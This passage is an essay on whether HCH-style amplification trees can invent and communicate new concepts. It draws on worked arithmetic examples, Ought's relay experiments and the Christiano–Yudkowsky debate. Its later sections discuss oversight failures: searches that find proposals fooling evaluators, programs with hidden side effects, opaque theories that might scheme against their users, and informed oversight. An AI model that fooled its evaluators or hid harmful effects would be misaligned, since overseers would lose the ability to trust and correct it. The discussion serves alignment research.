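Letting many people propose definitions assumes that they can express the right one in terms they already have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this must be true of any concept people learn by testing hypotheses, and concluded that nobody learns a fundamentally new concept this way. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out several versions of his argument. Suppose a psychologist shows you some objects and tells you which ones are "daxes". You guess that a dax is anything small or red, and further examples confirm it. But you could already think of things as small or red, so you have only learned which of your concepts the word stands for. And if you couldn't build a concept from ones you already had, you couldn't form the hypothesis.

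In 1981, Fodor suggested that people might at first have a compound concept only as a hypothesis, and could use it in reasoning and memory once they had confirmed it. By 2008 he believed that all concept learning is impossible. Rule and Piantadosi accept that people probably can't increase what they could express in theory, but reply that combining concepts changes what people can express in practice, because their time and memory are limited. They also argue that having a concept is a matter of degree.

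Fodor's puzzle shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. If "the concepts people already have" include everything people can define, the premise is false in many of the best-known cases, such as groups and Dirichlet characters, which mathematicians can define in older terms. If the phrase covers only concepts that someone has already singled out, the premise is much more plausible. With 100 basic terms, there are $10^{20}$ strings of ten terms, and almost nobody will have considered any particular one. The provers that failed on Boolos's inference could already express the definition they needed.

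Finding a definable concept is then a search, which people can divide by giving each worker part of the list. But checking a list of $10^{20}$ definitions, even at a million a second, would take about three million years. Someone has to know which parts of the list to ignore, and premise 3 is most plausible as a claim about this judgment.

### Finding a concept and judging one

Harth was more hopeful about debate than about HCH because people have an easier task in a debate. The workers in an HCH tree have to find a useful way to divide the question without knowing the answer. In a debate, an AI system that already has an answer proposes the division, and a human judge has to check only one of the resulting claims. Harth doubted that an HCH tree would be superintelligent, but he knew of no argument that debate couldn't work in principle. He was less sure that it would work in practice, because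 a report on debate suggested that honest debaters had serious trouble working out which of an opponent's claims was false.

He illustrated the difference with an exercise about a linear map $T$ from seven-dimensional space to itself. The task is to show that applying $T^2 + T + I$ over and over never sends every vector to 0, where $I$ leaves each vector unchanged. Because seven is odd, there is a nonzero vector $v$ with $Tv = \lambda v$ for some real number $\lambda$. Then

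$$(T^2 + T + I)v = (\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1)v = \left(\left(\lambda + \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac34\right)v.$$

Each application therefore multiplies $v$ by the same positive number and never gives 0. To find this proof, someone has to think of using $v$. But a judge who has never heard of linear maps can check that $\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1$ equals $(\lambda + \frac12)^2 + \frac34$.

The elementary proof of the prime number theorem shows the same difference on a larger scale. Mathematicians took 96 years to get from Chebyshev's bounds to this proof, but Erdős's paper is only 11 pages long. The paper uses Selberg's formula without proving it, because Selberg hadn't published his proof yet. Readers could treat the formula as a lemma and check everything else.

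Predicting whether a concept will be useful is much harder than checking a finished proof. Lean accepted the proof that Ilin and Nugent's agent wrote, for example, but an expert approved only one of its 62 definitions. However, an overseer doesn't usually need to know whether a concept will help with future problems. For a proof, the overseer only needs to know that every step is correct and that the definitions in the theorem mean what the overseer thinks they mean.

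A concept from physics also has to fit the world. Wentworth points out that non-experts often can't tell good expert work from sloppy work. In Christiano's example, an AI system proposes a particle accelerator. The overseer could ask the system to use its new concept to predict how existing accelerators behave, and then compare the predictions with measurements. The overseer could do this without understanding the concept, but it would test the concept only on existing accelerators, and the overseer has to decide about a new one.

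## Whether HCH can invent concepts and share them

In an HCH tree, copies of one person answer questions with the help of further copies. These copies have to invent their own concepts, unlike an overseer who is given a new concept to judge. Each copy also stops working after a fixed time, so a copy that finds a useful concept has to send it to the others in a message.

### What a concept does to a message

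Suppose Hugh, at the top of the tree, wants the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13. Since $100 = 64 + 32 + 4$, he asks three copies of himself for $7^{64}$, $7^{32}$ and $7^4$, and plans to multiply their answers and divide the product by 13.

| Power | Digits | Remainder on division by 13 |
|---|---|---|
| $7^4$ | 4 | 9 |
| $7^{32}$ | 28 | 3 |
| $7^{64}$ | 55 | 9 |
| $7^{100}$ | 85 | 9 |

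If a message can hold only 20 digits, two of the three answers don't fit. But the rules for congruence let the copies replace every number with its remainder before passing it on. By repeated squaring, they get

$$7^2 \equiv 10,\quad 7^4 \equiv 9,\quad 7^8 \equiv 3,\quad 7^{16} \equiv 9,\quad 7^{32} \equiv 3,\quad 7^{64} \equiv 9 \pmod{13}.$$

Hugh then calculates $9 \cdot 3 \cdot 9 = 243 \equiv 9$. Every answer he receives has at most two digits. This would still be true if the exponent were $10^{100}$, even though the power itself would have more than $10^{99}$ digits.

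Hugh saves work only if he knows to ask for remainders. If he asks for $7^{64}$, the copy who receives the question doesn't know that anyone will divide the result by 13. Even an expert on congruence would have no reason to mention it. Leaving out the context makes a question easier to answer separately, but here it also removes the fact that makes the concept relevant. Hugh could include the original problem in every question. That would add little reading in this case, but the background to a research problem might take longer to read than a worker's 15 minutes.

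### From one branch to another

Suppose a copy ten levels down needs the remainder of some large product and works out the rule for multiplying congruences. The copy above asked only for a number, so to spread the rule, the copy that found it has to add it to the answer, and every copy on the way up has to pass it on despite already having what it asked for. If the rule reaches a copy with another branch below it that could use the rule, that copy has to recognize this and include the rule in its questions to that branch, because the branches can't communicate directly. If each of the ten copies on the way up passes the rule on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top only about 11% of the time.

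If Hugh told everyone to report any general rule they find, then with 100 helpers and 15 minutes he would have nine seconds for each report. Judging which rules will be useful elsewhere is hard even for an expert with plenty of time. Every new copy also starts with the same knowledge as Hugh, so each one has to learn the concept again. This is fine for a rule that fits on one line, but a concept that takes ten minutes to learn leaves only five minutes to use it.

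### Pointers, longer exchanges and search

Ought built a prototype web app called Mosaic, in which people break questions into smaller ones and can use pointers. A pointer lets Hugh pass on a 55-digit number as "#7" without reading it. He could ask for the remainder of #7 on division by 13, and several copies of him could share the long division, each looking at a few digits. The 20-digit limit then no longer stops him, and nobody has to know about congruence. But pointers only make long material easier to handle. With an exponent of $10^{100}$, the copies would still have to work through all $10^{99}$ digits.

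Pointers can also stand for parts of a theory. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's proposal in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. In the comments, Christiano imagined a message about "the theory that satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for representing A and another for B. He thought that people could use this method to distribute anything they can formalise, because intuition is only a faster way to get the results that the formal rules would give. This is a good argument about using a theory that somebody has already stated, but it is less convincing about inventing one, because someone has to notice that A and B belong together.

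In the basic version of HCH, each question goes to a new copy who remembers nothing of earlier questions. Christiano also described a stronger version in which a worker can keep up an exchange with the same copy. A copy who had discovered the rule for multiplying congruences could explain it over several messages and answer follow-up questions, such as whether we can also cancel a common factor. (We can't always, since $2 \cdot 1 \equiv 2 \cdot 4 \pmod 6$ but 1 and 4 are not congruent modulo 6.) But longer exchanges are harder to imitate. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano saying that the simulated people could work for only a day, because there would not be enough training examples of people working for a month.

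The lack of links between branches may matter less than it seems. Christiano pointed out that a worker who needs something from another branch can ask that branch's question again, which reruns the whole subtree. This would waste an enormous amount of work in a real organisation, but in iterated amplification a trained model supplies most of the answers and only a few workers run at a time. The worker still has to know which question to ask again.

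Christiano suggested that HCH could arrive at strokes of insight through a search, in which some copies propose ideas more or less at random and others evaluate them. To find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13, the copies could look for a short form to replace each long number. They must be able to calculate the short form of a product from the short forms of its factors, and a number's short form must determine its remainder on division by 13.

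- The sum of the digits fails the first test. The digits of 3 and of 12 both add up to 3, but if we multiply each number by 4 we get 12 and 48, whose digits add up to 3 and 12.
- The last digit passes the first test and fails the second, because 13 and 23 both end in 3 but leave the remainders 0 and 10.
- The remainder on division by 13 passes both.

Many copies could share this search without any of them seeing the whole problem. But whoever wrote the two tests had already done much of the conceptual work. Christiano also warned that a powerful search might find a proposal that fools the evaluators instead of a good one. He thought the main question was whether people can decompose the evaluation securely.

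### Skill and distillation

Some knowledge is hard to put in a message. Christiano credited Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, with a clear version of the problem. A person may have learned a task so well that the method is stored only in their brain, and they can use it only when they see the same kind of input they learned from. If a worker receives the input in small pieces, they can't use that skill, and the workers in the tree have to figure out how to do the task from scratch.

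The experts Harth discusses in *Intuition* have skills of this kind, since they have learned to do more in a single step. He mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastering a field, though he doubts it is literally true. That would be 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes, and each copy of Hugh gets at most one session.

Christiano replied that HCH doesn't need to recover every skill its human has, as long as enough copies of a person who had never trained for a task could eventually work out a good way to do it. That may be possible in principle, but under this standard the tree can't simply rely on the expertise of whoever is in it.

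Distillation offers another way round the problem, because the trained model changes even though HCH's human doesn't. Suppose Hugh's team knows nothing about congruence and can multiply out only numbers of up to 20 digits. It can still find the remainders of $7^1$ to $7^{23}$ on division by 13, which begin

$$7, 10, 5, 9, 11, 12, 6, 3, 8, 4, 2, 1$$

and then start again from 7. A model trained on these answers might pick up the pattern. Since $100 = 8 \cdot 12 + 4$, it would give the fourth number, 9, as the remainder of $7^{100}$. Fermat's little theorem guarantees that the pattern continues, but neither Hugh nor the model needs to have heard of the theorem.

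In the next round, Hugh could use the model to answer questions that were previously out of reach. So distillation could add something like a new concept without any worker inventing it. But the model might have learned a different pattern that fits the first 23 answers and fails later. Hugh can't check by multiplying, and unless the model can output the rule, he can't explain it to anyone.

### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

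Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of an intelligent person who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy works for at most one day, which is long enough to understand algebra. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

The method uses information about how the slope of the error changes as we adjust the network's weights. The full information is a table called the Hessian, which has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights has a table with a trillion entries. The method avoids writing out the table by calculating only its product with a chosen list of a million numbers. Like congruence, this replaces an unmanageably large object with the part people need. But someone has to understand what the table is for to see that the product is enough. Yudkowsky chose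 the example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design.

He accepted that the workers could succeed by following mechanical instructions for an intelligent program that none of them understood. But then their good intentions would be useless, because people who each operate one small part of a computer can't tell whether the whole computer is doing good or harm. So he needed the workers, and not just the system, to understand the idea.

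In replies that MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, published with the essay, Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He hoped to combine the workers without introducing any process that optimises for something harmful. He thought their dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. He conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but expected that even people with short working lives would eventually reach good enough answers.

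The amount of time each worker gets mattered a great deal in the discussion. Christiano asked a critic whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week in turn, could match one scientist working for a year. The critic thought they probably could, because a new scientist might need only a day or two to learn what the earlier ones had found. But the critic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist working for a week. A worker who needs two days to learn the necessary concepts has five days left in a week to add to them, but can't even learn them in ten minutes.

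Christiano predicted that good demonstrations of tasks like this one would appear within one or two years. When someone asked two years later, he said progress on somewhat easier questions was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. He invited people to check again after another year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him.

### A relay of programmers

In its July 2018 *Progress update*, Ought reported that it had classified ways of decomposing thought and built two prototypes, Mosaic and a command-line version called Patchwork. Both made people work through a tree of questions and answers. Ought then began a separate project called Relay. Its purpose, according to the December 2018 *Progress update*, was to see what strategies people would come up with if they didn't have to use such a tree.

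Buck Shlegeris (2017), one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper, had proposed the game, in which one person works on a programming problem for ten minutes and then hands it to the next. His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. For instance, the digits of $345^3 = 41063625$ can be rearranged to make $384^3 = 56623104$ and $405^3 = 66430125$. He didn't expect to get far in ten minutes but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours.

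This problem has a small conceptual step of its own. Trying every rearrangement of eight digits takes up to 40,320 attempts. If we instead write each cube's digits in increasing order, all three of these cubes become 01234566, so we only have to look for cubes whose sorted digits match. A player who thinks of this can explain it in one sentence, and every later player can use it.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment that ran from September to November 2018, in which 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

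On one of the solved problems, the players quickly built on each other's work. Another attempt missed the correct answer by about 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a problem without finding the mistake, which was in a single line of code. No player had enough time to understand both the problem and the program.

A participant recalled sometimes receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Wentworth, who doubted from the start that the approach would work, heard a harsher account from someone who had taken part. In that account, people kept repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the problem alone in a few minutes.

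These results are discouraging, but they are weak evidence about HCH. Each problem received an average of 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 had five players or fewer, so many attempts ended before one person working alone would probably have finished. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay, since they had made no careful comparison with people working alone. The players also worked in a line, so they couldn't send out a question and receive the answer during their turn. They did have one advantage over workers in a tree, because they could all see the original problem.

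Relay mainly tests whether strangers can hand over their understanding in writing. It gives little evidence about whether they could invent a concept that nobody has, because people can solve Project Euler problems with known mathematics. Ought later used Mosaic for experiments in which each person saw only their own part of a tree. It also moved towards evaluating arguments, and by January 2020 it was reporting experiments in which people checked arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

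### Would perfect colleagues do better?

Wentworth's main objection is that we already know how badly people divide intellectual work, because companies try to do it every day. He expects a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contracts would. For centuries, people have had good economic reasons to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution.

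Defenders of HCH can reply that its workers all want the same thing and cost nothing, unlike the staff of a company. Most economic explanations of why organisations are inefficient assume that their members have conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is personal experience, but it fits the example of $7^{64}$, where Hugh and his copy want the same thing and still miss the saving.

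He also worried about which ideas would spread through a very large tree. A worker far down might ignore the question and argue persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Others may pass this argument up the tree because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top could be the most persuasive of an enormous number. A true and useful concept has to compete with these, and it may be less exciting. So asking everyone to pass on interesting ideas would help spread misleading arguments as well as the rule for congruence.

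Christiano's plans give some support to Wentworth's pessimism. Before the relay results were published, Wentworth asked him what he would do if the experiments failed, and Christiano said he would return to more foundational research. By 2022, according to Wentworth, Christiano had largely done so.

### Language models as the workers

Language models can replace people in such experiments, which avoids participants' boredom. In an early test on EleutherAI's blog, GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems with one, two or three levels of nesting, all at once or one step at a time.

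| Levels of nesting | Correct in one go | Correct step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the problems helped at every level, and at the third it made a correct answer more than ten times as likely. But accuracy still fell quickly, because one wrong step makes the result wrong. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The model also didn't have to find the decomposition, since the brackets in an arithmetic problem show where to split it.

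The models of 2026 are far more reliable, and Lean catches the mistakes they make in proofs. The Claude agents that formalised Fermat's last theorem also had a shared store of statements that every agent could search, which HCH lacks. An agent that needed a lemma from another branch could find it there instead of waiting for a common ancestor to pass it down. This is a much better way to share concepts than a strict tree, although it spreads faulty definitions as easily as good ones. But these agents were following a known proof, so they had little need to invent concepts.

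### When an opaque model supplies the concept

Suppose people accept that a tree can't find the concept and let a large model propose it instead. If the concept comes with a formal proof, little changes for the overseer, because a proof assistant can check the proof regardless of how the model produced the concept.

The situation is different if the model provides only a procedure that seems to work. Suppose it gives every whole number a label from 0 to 12 and provides a table for multiplying labels, but no explanation of what the labels mean. Checkers could try 100,000 random products. If the labels worked every time, the checkers could be fairly confident that fewer than three products in 100,000 fail. But a calculation with a million multiplications could still contain up to about 30 mistakes. If someone told the checkers that a label is the remainder on division by 13, they could prove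 the rule for all numbers and stop testing.

Random tests are even less useful if the failures aren't random. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. A concept that makes good predictions could also have other effects that are hard to detect.

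Christiano worried that a theory people can only run mechanically might itself be pursuing some goal. He proposed having a more capable overseer, with access to the model's internal workings, examine how the model arrives at its output. He called this problem informed oversight. He was hopeful because a theory that schemes against its users has to contain the reasoning for doing so, and people might be able to decompose the search for that reasoning even if they couldn't decompose the invention of the theory. But he described informed oversight as a hard, unsolved problem.

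When a concept is opaque, the overseer can no longer supervise every step. In Ought's terms, the concept puts an outcome-based step inside a process-based system. Iterated amplification can produce such steps by itself. For example, when Hugh's model answers 9 for the remainder of $7^{100}$, Hugh can check how he used the answer, but not why it is right.
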